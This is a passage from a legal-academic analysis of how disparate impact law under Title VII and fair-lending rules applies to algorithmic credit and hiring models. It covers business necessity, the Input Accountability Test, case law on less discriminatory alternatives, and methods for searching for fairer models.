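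Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Market Power and Inequality* (2007) that a practice with a disparate impact should be justified only if a firm in a competitive market would have adopted it. He argued against the most lenient reading of business necessity, under which any practice that raises profit would count as necessary. Suppose the only bank in a town charges more to customers who are unlikely to look elsewhere, and most of those customers are Black. Under Ayres's standard, the extra profit would be no defence, because the bank could not earn it if rivals could undercut it. A higher charge that covered a higher risk of default would be justified, since competing banks would have to charge it too.

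### Creditworthiness as the accepted need in lending

Courts have accepted only one business objective, creditworthiness, as a justification for unequal lending outcomes, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a lender's argument that competitive "market forces" explained why Black borrowers received worse terms than white borrowers, because that argument would have let lenders set prices on grounds unrelated to credit risk.

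The law is less clear about how strong the link to creditworthiness must be. The former official commentary to Regulation B, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required only that a practice meet a "legitimate business need". In its main example, which Fagan quotes, a lender sets a minimum income for an overdraft, which may reject women and minority applicants more often than others. The commentary treated the minimum as probably lawful if there was a "demonstrable relationship between the income requirement and creditworthiness" for the amount of credit involved. A minimum income of $60,000 might well help to predict who repays a $20,000 credit line, but it would be hard to defend for a $300 overdraft.

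In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a weaker test for home loans. A lender whose model was challenged could have won by showing that none of the inputs was a substitute for a protected trait and that the model was "predictive of risk or other valid objective". Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, object that the proposal set no minimum accuracy. If 5.1 percent of borrowers defaulted in mostly Black neighbourhoods and 5.0 percent elsewhere, neighbourhood would predict risk. A lender could then have refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, unless the court classed neighbourhood as a substitute for race.

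### The Input Accountability Test

Bartlett and colleagues wanted a standard that would catch redlining and still let lenders use imperfect predictors. They modeled it on *Dothard*. A variable such as height varies partly with strength, which the employer may legitimately want, and partly for reasons unrelated to strength. Their Input Accountability Test checks whether the unrelated part is correlated with a protected trait.

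The analyst first settles on a legitimate target, here the strength that a guard needs. Using records of existing employees, the analyst then regresses the proxy on the target:

height = a + b × strength + residual.

The residual is the part of each person's height that strength does not account for. A second regression relates it to the protected trait:

residual = c + d × (woman).

If d is close to zero, the variable passes. If not, equally strong men and women differ in average height, and Bartlett and colleagues would have the employer drop the variable.

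Suppose a prison has four male and four female guards with the strengths and heights below, and the job requires a strength of 60.

| Strength | Height predicted from strength | Man's height (residual) | Woman's height (residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.5 in | 68 in (+2.5) | 63 in (−2.5) |
| 60 | 66.5 in | 69 in (+2.5) | 64 in (−2.5) |
| 70 | 67.5 in | 70 in (+2.5) | 65 in (−2.5) |
| 80 | 68.5 in | 71 in (+2.5) | 66 in (−2.5) |

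The first regression gives height = 60.5 + 0.1 × strength, so height predicts strength. But every man's residual is +2.5 inches and every woman's is −2.5, so d = −5 and height fails the test. A minimum height of 67 inches would qualify all four men, including the one who is too weak, and exclude all four women, including the three who are strong enough.

A test of muscle mass might also misjudge people by several points, but it would pass if its errors averaged zero for both sexes. A perfect strength test would pass too, even if it admitted more men than women because more men were strong. The method allows unequal results that come from differences in the target.

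Bartlett and colleagues also ran a simulation with 800 employees and 1,200 applicants. A minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches excluded 93 percent of the female applicants and 61 percent of the men. Among employees, women were about 35 percentage points less likely than men to reach that height after the first regression controlled for strength. For a muscle-mass cutoff, the difference was about one point and could easily have arisen by chance. When they enlarged the sample to two million, a difference of 0.13 points in the muscle measure became statistically significant, although they had built the measure to be unbiased. In samples that large, the size of d is more informative than its statistical significance.

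Running the two regressions separately can understate the gap between men and women. Suppose the men's strengths ran from 60 to 90 and the women's from 40 to 70, with the same 5-inch gap between equally strong men and women. The first regression would attribute part of the men's extra height to their greater strength, and the gap in residuals would shrink to 2.8 inches. In a small sample, a biased variable might then pass. Regressing height on strength and sex together recovers the full 5 inches.

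A variable can pass the Input Accountability Test and still misjudge one group. In the simulation, muscle mass equals strength plus random error with a standard deviation of 5. Male applicants' strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and female applicants' averages 44 with a standard deviation of 6. A man who scores 64 therefore has an expected strength of about 61, and a woman with the same score about 56, because a high score is more likely to be inflated by random error in a group where few people are that strong. The measure meets one standard, that equally strong men and women get the same score on average, but fails a second, that men and women with the same score are equally strong on average. An employer generally cannot satisfy both unless the measure is perfect or the groups have the same distribution of strength. The Input Accountability Test enforces the first standard,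 while a lender who wants every score to mean the same default risk for every group is applying the second.

The test is also stricter than the cases it is based on. Alabama lost *Dothard* because it had no evidence, so the Court did not decide whether an employer may use a valid predictor that disadvantages one sex. Income might fail the test, even though the commentary gives it as an example of a probably lawful requirement. If white borrowers earn more than Black borrowers who are equally likely to repay, the variation in income that is unrelated to repayment correlates with race, and a lender following the test would have to stop using income.

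Bartlett and colleagues insist on dropping such variables because they distrust Pope and Sydnor's method, which keeps a variable and removes its proxy effect. They simulate a college that admits students on a test score that is half aptitude and half family wealth. White and non-white applicants have the same aptitude, but the white applicants are much richer. By my calculation from their assumptions, the score explains about 12 percent of the variation in college performance. A cutoff based on it labels 465 of 500 white students and 13 of 500 non-white students as qualified. Adjusting the weight on the score does not help here, because a single variable ranks people in the same order whatever its weight.

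A model can lose little predictive power when variables that fail the test are excluded. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, reports a credit-scoring trial in which applying the test lowered a standard measure of the model's fit from 0.108 to 0.1054, or about 2 percent. This is only one trial, and a lender whose best predictors all failed the test could lose much more.

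### When a model justifies itself

Most lenders and employers train a model to predict an outcome and keep the version that predicts best, without applying anything like this test. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that such a model will satisfy business necessity almost automatically. Data mining selects variables because they correlate with a chosen outcome, so if the outcome is legitimate, the variables are related to it by construction. Plaintiffs can still win by proving a less discriminatory alternative, so unequal outcomes remain relevant even when the target is job related, contrary to a conclusion that Salem, Desai and Gupta attribute to some scholars in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022). But if Barocas and Selbst are right, the business necessity step offers no protection against a competently built model, and most of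 the argument moves to the choice of target and the quality of the records used to measure it.

An accurate model can still have the wrong target. If a lender trained a model to predict profit rather than default, the model might very accurately identify borrowers who accept high prices without shopping around, but accepting a high price does not make a borrower creditworthy. An employer can also choose a sound quality and demand too much of it, as the plaintiffs alleged in *Lanning*. If a job requires a strength score of 60 and the employer trains its model to find people who score 80, the model may identify them without error and still exclude qualified women.

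Even with the right target, the records used as labels may measure it badly. A company that trains a model on hours spent in the office as a measure of productivity will undervalue people who work efficiently and leave early to collect their children. Salem and colleagues describe a screening algorithm that Amazon developed but did not use, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's" because of the company's past hiring. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that a widely used health algorithm measured sickness by the cost of a patient's care. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier than they were. A validation study using the same cost records would have found the algorithm accurate.

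The Input Accountability Test has the same weakness. If supervisors underrate strong women, an analyst who uses their ratings as the measure of strength may find no bias in height, because the ratings already contain part of the bias. Bartlett and colleagues suggest checking one measure of the target against another. When they regressed biased supervisors' ratings on muscle mass in a simulation, women's ratings were about nine points lower than men's after allowing for muscle. The check works only if the employer has a second measure it has reason to trust.

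Another problem for lenders is that they can observe repayment only by people who received loans. Bartlett and colleagues imagine a loan officer who approves applicants in low-paid occupations only if they are well dressed, and suppose that the well-dressed applicants are safer. Borrowers in those occupations would then have low default rates, and a model trained on their records would wrongly treat everyone in those occupations as a good risk.

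Courts can also use these problems to find that a model has not been validated, which answers Barocas and Selbst. The model has to predict outcomes for people it was not trained on, and those people have to resemble the applicants. Correlation in the training data is not enough, because a lender that tries 1,000 useless variables and keeps those that pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold will keep about 50. Albemarle failed because the people it studied did not resemble the applicants and because its labels were vague, although some of its correlations were genuine.

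The target must also match the stated purpose. In *Sharif v. New York State Education Department* (1989), New York used SAT scores to award scholarships for high school achievement, which put girls at a disadvantage. The SAT is designed to predict performance in college, and a federal judge found no adequate relationship between the scores and the high school achievement the scholarships were supposed to reward.

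Models may be easier to validate than people. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that an algorithm is a single process that plaintiffs can identify and challenge, whereas human thinking is "the original black box". A court can rerun a model on past applicants and compare its predictions with what happened, which it cannot do with a manager's impressions from an interview. The argument holds only if someone obtains the model and its training data. Without them, the company's own report of the model's accuracy may be the only evidence.

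### What a lender's profits revealed

Coots and colleagues, who include Robert Bartlett from the Input Accountability project, examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. They had unusually good access, including all the inputs to the platform's risk model. The platform approves and prices loans automatically and does not use race or sex. The researchers asked whether credit risk explained the differences in what it charged.

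Their method comes from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable after defaults. A group whose loans earn more profit has probably paid too much for its risk. The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, and those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. So, relative to other borrowers, women paid more than their risk warranted and Black borrowers paid less.

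Coots and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the lower profits on loans to men and Black borrowers. The first was that lenders often want a higher return on riskier loans, so lower profits could reflect lower risk. But men and Black borrowers defaulted more than others, and the platform's own profit targets for them were among the highest. The second was that men and Black borrowers might have been better at turning down expensive offers. The researchers used later applications to estimate what profits would have been if everyone had accepted the first offer, and profits on these groups were still lower.

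The most likely cause was error in the platform's risk model. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, which excluded race and sex. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The loan records supported this explanation. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

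The reconstructed model had an accuracy score of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. It predicts default, which would be enough to justify using it on a lenient reading of business necessity, but this does not show that creditworthiness justifies every price difference the model produces. Adding estimates of race and sex to the inputs raised the score only to 0.667 but aligned predicted and actual default rates for every group. The change would also have lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised it by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

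Coots and colleagues conclude that such pricing gaps could amount to an unlawful disparate impact, while the statistical fix would be disparate treatment. They allow that other inputs might close the gaps, but do not know which. Their evidence is limited because they had to infer race and sex from names and addresses, studied a single lender, and based their explanation on a reconstruction of its model. They also examined only the prices of loans that the platform made, so a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans fairly would show no gap in profits.

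## What counts as a less discriminatory alternative

A bank or employer that proves business necessity can still lose at the third step, where the plaintiffs may offer a less discriminatory alternative, or LDA. Title VII does not specify how plaintiffs must prove that the alternative would shrink the disparity, how well it must perform, when it counts as available or what counts as an employer's refusal to adopt it. In 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but the Supreme Court had said very little about alternatives by then. Lower courts have had to work out the details, often in cases about police officers and firefighters.

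### The Boston hair test

The First Circuit had to consider all of these questions in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016). From 1999 to 2006, the Boston Police Department tested the hair of thousands of officers, cadets and applicants for cocaine and other drugs. More than 99 percent of the white people tested and more than 98 percent of the Black people tested passed. Eight officers, a cadet and a newly hired 911 operator, all Black, sued after testing positive for cocaine. Nine had lost a job or a job offer, and the department had suspended the tenth. Their experts argued that hair can absorb cocaine from its surroundings, and that Black people's hair is more likely to do so, especially after certain cosmetic treatments.

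The first trial judge thought the gap was too small to matter, since a ratio of 98 to 99 is far above four-fifths. The appeals court disagreed in 2014 because the difference was statistically significant. In 2016 it accepted that the hair test was job related, since the test correctly cleared almost everyone. As an alternative, the plaintiffs proposed keeping the hair test, giving anyone who failed it a series of random urine tests, and punishing only people who failed one of the urine tests.

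The judges thought a jury could find this alternative equally effective. Urine tests can detect cocaine for about two days and hair tests for up to ninety, but random urine tests spread over more than ninety days would cover the same period. The department already trusted urine tests for officers who failed the hair test and admitted using drugs. These officers could return to work after a 45-day unpaid suspension and rehabilitation, subject to three years of random urine testing. Because the department already ran these tests, a jury could also find that the alternative would cost about the same, although testing every officer's urine often enough to replace the hair test might have been prohibitively expensive.

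The department objected that nobody had measured the alternative's racial effect on a large sample. The court answered that a new study is unnecessary when the direction of the change is obvious. Replacing a height requirement with a coin toss, for example, would narrow the gap between men and women. Similarly, if the hair test wrongly accused some Black officers whom urine tests would have cleared, fewer Black officers would have lost their jobs under urine testing, and the racial gap would have narrowed.

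The word "refuses" was harder to apply. It could mean that the employer knew of a better practice, that somebody had proposed one, or only that one existed. The judges rejected the view that an employer must know the alternative would meet its needs with less impact, because plaintiffs would have to prove something close to intentional discrimination. They did not choose among the other readings. Both sides relied on Seventh Circuit cases, so the court followed those and asked whether the department had an opportunity to adopt the alternative. The earliest evidence of such an opportunity was a June 2003 affidavit in which the plaintiffs' expert proposed it. Only people whom the department punished after receiving that proposal could continue with their claims.

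The First Circuit decided only what a jury could find and did not decide whether the alternative was in fact better. The case went to trial in 2018 and settled in 2023 for $2.6 million, according to *Righting a Wrong* (2024), a podcast by the plaintiffs' law firm, WilmerHale. The Associated Press's *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023) reported that the money went to three officers and a cadet and that the city had dropped the hair test in 2021.

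### How much less disparity, and at what cost

No statute or leading case specifies how much smaller an alternative's disparity must be. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites complaints about this gap going back to 1977. Fagan would accept any improvement, counting a new lending model as less disparate if it approves just one more divorced applicant than the old one.

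One more approval would be unlikely to persuade a judge that an alternative reduces the disparity. If the mortgage lender with approval rates of 60 and 40 percent approved one more of its 1,000 Black applicants, the gap would narrow from 20 points to 19.9, and next month's applicants might reverse the difference. Courts reject speculative alternatives, and the First Circuit requires statistical evidence of the improvement as strong as the evidence of the original disparity, unless the improvement is self-evident. Such evidence is easier to produce for models, because the current model and the alternative can score the same past applicants.

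There is more disagreement about how well an alternative must perform. In 1988 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that it must be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice, in a part of her opinion that only three other justices joined. A majority adopted her wording in *Wards Cove* a year later, and Congress then overrode the decision. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative need only be comparable. Some courts still require "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternatives, while others accept "comparably as effective" ones. The Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected the requirement of equal effectiveness for housing in 2013. In 2021 the Federal Housing Finance Agency gave the example of a mortgage model factor that sharply lowers approvals of Black borrowers but only marginally improves risk prediction. The agency said that a lender that kept the factor would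 break the law, because the model without it was a less discriminatory alternative.

Plaintiffs can still lose under the looser wording. In *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta* (1993), Black firefighters challenged a rule requiring them to be clean-shaven. Many had a skin condition, far more common among Black men, that causes infections after shaving. The Eleventh Circuit required only an alternative that was "comparably as effective", but the firefighters lost because they lacked evidence that very short beards were safe.

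An alternative can qualify even if it costs the employer money. In 1971, in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, the Fourth Circuit held that avoiding the expense of changing a practice does not justify keeping it. In 1991, the Third Circuit told a New Jersey town to abandon its residents-only hiring rule, although the town would have to process more applications. But courts have rejected alternatives with high costs, particularly when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. The EEOC suggested in 1971 that the expense an employer must bear should rise with the size of the impact.

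### Availability in the Chicago promotion cases

The plaintiffs in the Seventh Circuit's *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006) lost because they had not shown that a less discriminatory alternative was available when the city made the promotions they challenged. In 1994 some 4,700 police officers competed for promotion to sergeant, and the city ranked them by exam score. Both sides agreed that the exam put Black and Hispanic officers at a disadvantage and that it was job related. On 16 January 1997 a task force appointed by the mayor recommended that the city base 30 percent of future promotions on merit, as judged by supervisors. On 22 February the city promoted another group from the exam list alone. It first used merit in promotions to sergeant in August 1998.

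In the Seventh Circuit's *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), a suit over the 1998 promotions, the city conceded that choosing 30 percent of sergeants by merit was about as valid as relying on the exam. The court judged validity by whether the last officer promoted on merit would be roughly as qualified as the lowest scorer promoted by exam. Despite that concession, the majority in *Adams* held that the alternative had not been available in February 1997, because the city had no tested procedure for judging merit among officers who had never supervised anyone and needed about nineteen months to create and introduce one.

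Judge Ann Williams argued in dissent that an alternative does not become unavailable just because the employer is still studying it. The city had introduced merit promotions for lieutenants only eight days after a recommendation. The majority answered that only 765 candidates had competed to become lieutenants, all of whom had records as supervisors.

Williams's view suits software better than the majority's. Chicago had to write criteria, train nominators and set up reviews, whereas a bank that drops a variable and retrains its model may need only days. Under the majority's reasoning, though, plaintiffs would be wise to give the bank a finished model with test results rather than suggest that somebody could build one.

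### Fewer proxies or smaller gaps

Courts compare what happens to people under each practice. Fagan instead ranks models by proxy power. The two approaches can favour different models.

Suppose a lender with 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants is choosing between two rules. Rule A approves anyone with a credit score above a cutoff. Rule B approves anyone who has spent at least three years in the same job and has total debts below a limit. White applicants have longer job records on average, so 80 percent of them meet the job requirement, compared with 60 percent of Black applicants. But more white applicants have mortgages, so only 60 percent of them meet the debt requirement, compared with 80 percent of Black applicants. Within each group, applicants who meet one requirement are no more or less likely to meet the other, so Rule B approves 48 percent of each group (80 percent of 60 percent).

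| Requirement | White applicants who meet it | Black applicants who meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: credit score | 530 | 430 |
| Rule B: three years in the same job | 800 | 600 |
| Rule B: debts below the limit | 600 | 800 |
| Rule B: both requirements | 480 | 480 |

Each rule approves 960 people. Suppose 5 percent of the people approved under either rule would default, so the rules are equally accurate. Rule A has one proxy, whose correlation with race is 0.10. Rule B has two, each with a correlation of 0.22. By Fagan's product method, Rule B has about twice the proxy power of Rule A, so he would prefer Rule A, even though it produces a gap of 10 percentage points and Rule B produces none.

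The law favours Rule B. The statute is about disparate impact, and the First Circuit asked whether fewer Black officers would lose their jobs, not whether urine tests contained fewer proxies. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a less discriminatory model as one with a smaller difference in selection rates. Fagan himself switches to outcomes at times. He counts loans in his example about divorced borrowers, and in his promotions example the better model promotes a more balanced group.

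In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test as the first hurdle for promotion, and 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this final result did not excuse the test. A Black applicant rejected under Rule B for a short job record could argue by analogy that the job requirement excludes 40 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white ones. The lender would have a better answer if debts and job record fed into a single score, so that low debts could make up for a short job record. The justices in *Teal* compared pass rates, however, not the strength of proxies.

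Proxy power is a reasonable guide when every proxy favours the same group, but it is easy to manipulate. Fagan worries that a university could choose its students by a secret process, then construct an innocent-looking formula with little proxy power that picks the same people. He suggests limiting the number of variables or making the university announce its formula in advance. A court that compared admission rates would need neither safeguard, because the rates would be the same whatever formula the university offered.

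### The undergraduate-major example

In Fagan's main hiring example, an employer has 100 vacancies and a model that predicts how much annual profit each candidate would bring in. One of its inputs is undergraduate major, which is strongly correlated with sex. The model picks 60 men and 40 women when major is included, and 50 of each when it is left out. Either way, the predicted profit averages $200,000 a person, or $20 million in total, because other variables make up for the missing one.

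If 500 men and 500 women applied, the model that uses major would select 12 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.67. Without major, both rates would be 10 percent. Fagan concludes that the employer can no longer easily claim business necessity and must remove major from the model. Under Title VII's order of steps, the employer might still establish business necessity by showing that major predicts performance. It would then lose at the next step if it refused to switch to the model without major.

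The result depends on accurate projections. Each $20 million total is a different model's forecast for the people it rated highest, and a model tends to overrate those people. Fagan would check the models by comparing their average errors in predicting existing employees' profit. This helps, but a model can be accurate about most employees and poor at identifying the best 100. A more direct test would use each model to pick the best people from a group of past hires left out of its training data, then compare the profits those people actually made.

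Fagan also generalizes too far from the example when he says that an employer can safely remove any variable correlated with sex if accuracy does not suffer, and that doing so will reduce indirect discrimination. Rule B is a counterexample. If the lender dropped the debt limit, it would approve 800 white and 600 Black applicants, creating a 20-point gap where there had been none. A lender or employer that removes a variable therefore has to measure the gap again.

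Improving the balance for one group can also harm another. Fagan imagines that adding military history to the hiring model would balance the sexes but lead to fewer offers for Native Americans. He suggests choosing the model with the lowest average proxy power across protected classes. But Title VII protects each group separately, so a Native American applicant could still bring a claim, and the low average would not be a defense.

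### When the alternative costs a little

In Fagan's harder case, a variable that produces a very unequal workforce also adds $100 a year to the profit from the average employee. For 100 hires that is $10,000 out of $20 million, or 0.05 percent. The employer can keep the variable if courts require an alternative to be equally effective, but almost certainly has to drop it if a comparable alternative is enough.

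The difference is too small for the employer to detect. If individual profits typically differ from the average by $50,000, the average for 100 hires will vary by about $5,000 through chance alone, fifty times that difference. Fagan suggests that courts might develop a standard of "practical equivalence" for such cases. He is uneasy about it because telling an employer to accept slightly less profit in effect gives it a new goal.

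Fagan would rather use the cap on proxy power described earlier, perhaps set at five points, and treat any two models under it as equally acceptable. In his example, adding race raises R-squared by 4 points in a model with five proxies and by 6 points in a model with ten, so only the first model falls under a five-point cap. A cap is cheap to enforce, and companies can know in advance whether they comply. Fagan thinks caps would suit lending and admissions better than fast-changing fields, and accepts that a cap set too high or too low would cause errors.

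As the earlier comparison of lenders showed, the rise in R-squared can be smallest for the model that relies most on race. Even with a sound measure of proxy power, a cap on it would be inappropriate here, because the dispute is about how much performance the employer must give up. Under a cap of 5 points, an employer with a score of 6 would have to drop the variable whether it was worth $100 or $10,000 per employee. An employer with a score of 4 could keep it for a gain of $100 per employee, however few women it hired. Congress would also have to change the law to make a cap decisive, because plaintiffs who prove a Title VII claim win whether or not the model meets a cap.

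A tolerance set case by case measures the right thing but is less predictable. Black and colleagues describe how an independent monitor applied one to Upstart, the online lender. The monitor saw a strong case for treating an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of error of Upstart's own model. Upstart rejected this approach, saying the alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The monitorship ended without agreement on how to judge equivalence.

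Under the monitor's method, the same loss of accuracy could count as equivalent at a small lender but as a real loss at a large one, because margins of error shrink as data grow. A lender with a hundred times as many loans has a margin about a tenth as wide. A limit set in money would avoid this problem. A regulator could, for example, treat any alternative that cost less than half a percent of projected profit as comparable, and judge larger losses on the EEOC's old sliding scale. Companies would get much of the certainty Fagan wants, but would have to drop the $100 variable.

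### Who has to search

Plaintiffs currently have to find the less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues would require the company to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for one before using its model. They rely on model multiplicity, the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but decide differently. If such models almost always exist, a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to pick the one with the smallest gap between groups by chance, and finding that model depends on how much effort someone puts into searching.

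Black and colleagues argue that a practice is hardly necessary if a modest search would have turned up an equally good one with less disparate impact. Some authorities support them. In *Lorillard*, the Fourth Circuit made the absence of acceptable alternatives part of the employer's burden. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 expected employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), the Eighth Circuit required an employer to show that other measures could not produce the same result. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 puts the burden of showing an alternative on the plaintiff, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet recognised a duty to search for a better algorithm.

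The duty to search for less discriminatory models would have four parts. A company would collect or estimate its applicants' protected traits, measure disparities before and after launch, search for less discriminatory models and record why it stopped searching, and have a procedure for adopting the models it found. Courts would presume that a company without these processes had failed to meet the duty. They would expect more effort where the disparity was larger, and would not accept money already spent on a bad model as a defense. Plaintiffs could still win by finding an alternative that a reasonable search had missed.

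Fagan would leave the burden where it is, mainly because of incentives. A company that searches also decides when to stop, and one that profits from discrimination has reason to stop early or to lie. A judge would then have to go through a complicated record to decide whether the search was reasonable. He proposes a competition instead. Somebody sets aside test data that resemble the company's applicants, and neither side sees them until both have built a model. The winner is the model that achieves the goal with the least proxy power. This would work even against a committee of managers whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Suppose the committee considers 300 people for promotion and rejects all the women. Plaintiffs could offer a model that projected the same profit and promoted a more balanced group. (Fagan's own version concerns workers over forty, but the federal age statute does not ask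 employers about alternatives.)

Black and colleagues argue that plaintiffs seldom get as far as proposing an alternative. A rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved, and would need the model, its training data, a record of the choices behind it, money and expertise. Developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy, so checking the gap in outcomes between groups at the same time takes little extra work. The Upstart monitor needed most of two years to identify alternatives, even with the company cooperating, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one.

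Fagan suggests that class actions, contingency fees or a philanthropist could pay for the work, although he concedes that arbitration clauses and strict pleading rules often block class claims. For data, he points to public datasets, synthetic records and new disclosure rules. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because a bank that trained its model on a million of its own loans would usually beat plaintiffs who trained theirs on a public dataset, even if a fairer model existed. The result would then depend on access to data, unless the court made the bank share its training records as well as the test set.

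A duty to search reasonably has the opposite weakness, because the company writes the record that the court uses to judge it. But it avoids the perverse incentive of a narrower proposal. Black and colleagues cite a 2019 article that would make an employer liable for past decisions only if it had "actually considered and rejected" the better model, so an employer could protect itself by never looking. The article's concern is that it is unfair to punish a company for missing a model nobody had found. Black and colleagues address this by excusing a company that searched reasonably and found nothing.

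The two proposals could work together. A company would search for alternatives while building its model, when searching is easiest, and plaintiffs with access to the same data could test the result against a model of their own. The models would have to be compared by the size of the gap in outcomes rather than by proxy power, or Rule A would be chosen.

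## How an alternative model is searched for, and what a search can prove

A search for a less discriminatory model, whether by the lender or the plaintiffs, relies on model multiplicity, the fact that equally accurate models can produce different decisions.

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply for a loan, and 400 in each group would repay. Two models both reject everyone who would default, but they also reject some applicants who would repay. Model A wrongly rejects 30 white and 70 Black applicants, and Model B wrongly rejects 50 from each group. Each model makes 100 mistakes, so both are 90 percent accurate, and a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer Model B. But Model A approves 74 percent of white applicants and 66 percent of Black applicants, while Model B approves 70 percent of each.

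Models differ partly because training involves chance. A developer usually picks a random part of the data to train on, and some methods add more randomness. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the records.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained millions of models on public records of incomes, employment and mortgage applications. For a given dataset and type of model, the gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 percentage points from model to model, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5. But they trained each model on only 3,000 records and used many different samples, so a lender with one dataset of a million loans would probably see less variation.

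### Ways to search

The simplest search removes variables. In a "drop-one" analysis, the developer removes one variable, retrains the model, records its accuracy and the gap in approvals, then restores the variable and moves on to the next. A model with 50 variables needs only 50 retrainings. But the other 49 variables may carry the same information about race, a problem called redundant encoding. Dropping every possible pair would take 1,225 retrainings, and trying every combination would take more than a quadrillion.

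Another approach changes the training data. Suppose 450 of 500 white borrowers and 350 of 500 Black borrowers repaid. The developer can weight the records so that both groups appear to repay at the overall rate of 80 percent. White borrowers who repaid get a weight of 0.89 and those who defaulted get 2, while the weights for Black borrowers are 1.14 and 0.67. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to use proxies for race. If the original difference came from biased records, the weights may correct it. If it reflects real differences in income or savings, the model will underestimate the risk of lending to Black applicants. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a study led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, that methods of this kind can substantially alter the original data.

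A developer can also retrain the model many times on the same data set, changing the random starting point, the sample of records, or settings such as tree depth. After discarding any model that is not accurate enough, the developer keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups. This method uses race or sex only to compare finished models.

A disparity penalty builds the comparison into the training. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, the computer minimises

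prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ sets how much a point of gap matters. Suppose one model has an error of 10 percent and a gap of 8 points, and another has an error of 10.4 percent and a gap of 2 points. With λ at zero, the computer prefers the first. With λ at 0.1, their totals are 10.8 and 10.6, so it prefers the second. By raising λ in steps, the developer can trace how much accuracy each further reduction in the gap costs. Samad and colleagues report that a related technique, which pushes the model to give different groups similar spreads of scores, cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13 percent without loss of accuracy. A penalty can also be combined with repeated retraining. When Hays and colleagues used software that limits the gap during training, gaps shrank overall but still varied considerably from one model to the next.

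These methods usually start from one type of model. Samad and colleagues propose a "horizontal" search that compares whole families, such as logistic regressions and random forests, before anyone fine-tunes a model. They apply to 2021 mortgage records a technique that Lee and Floridi had tried on records from 2011. The developer chooses measures of the lender's aims and of harm to minority borrowers, builds one model of each type, and plots each model's results on both measures. Someone then has to choose openly between the models. The search takes little computation because it needs only a handful of models. The choice of family can matter. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, found that random forests served the decision-maker best on both their datasets but also had the widest gaps between groups.

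Public mortgage records, however, are a poor basis for judging business needs because they show whether lenders approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. A model that accurately predicts approvals reproduces lenders' past decisions, including any discriminatory ones.

All these methods need the protected trait, or an estimate of it, at least to measure the gap between groups, and lawyers disagree about when using it is lawful.

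### An exact search

A developer who tries some of these methods and finds nothing better has only weak evidence that no better model exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, designed a search that returns either a less discriminatory model from a defined set or a certificate that the set contains none.

They measure a lender's mistakes with two rates. The false-negative rate is the share of people who would repay whom the model refuses. The false-positive rate is the share of people who would default whom it approves. The search looks for the model that solves this problem:

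minimise the difference in false-negative rates between groups,

subject to: overall false-negative rate ≤ current model's rate + slack,

and overall false-positive rate ≤ current model's rate + slack.

The slack, or how much worse an alternative's overall error rates may be than the current model's, is normally zero. Suppose the current model refuses 80 of 400 men who would repay and 80 of 200 women who would repay. Its false-negative rates are 20 percent for men and 40 percent for women, a gap of 20 points, and 26.7 percent overall. A model that refused 100 of those men and 56 of those women would have rates of 25 and 28 percent, a gap of 3 points, and 26 percent overall. It would qualify as an alternative if it also approved no more defaulters than the current model.

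Gillis and colleagues limit both lending to people who default and rejecting people who would repay, because a limit on accuracy alone would not protect the lender's profits. If a default costs as much as three good loans earn, a model that approved ten more good borrowers and ten more defaulters would be just as accurate but less profitable.

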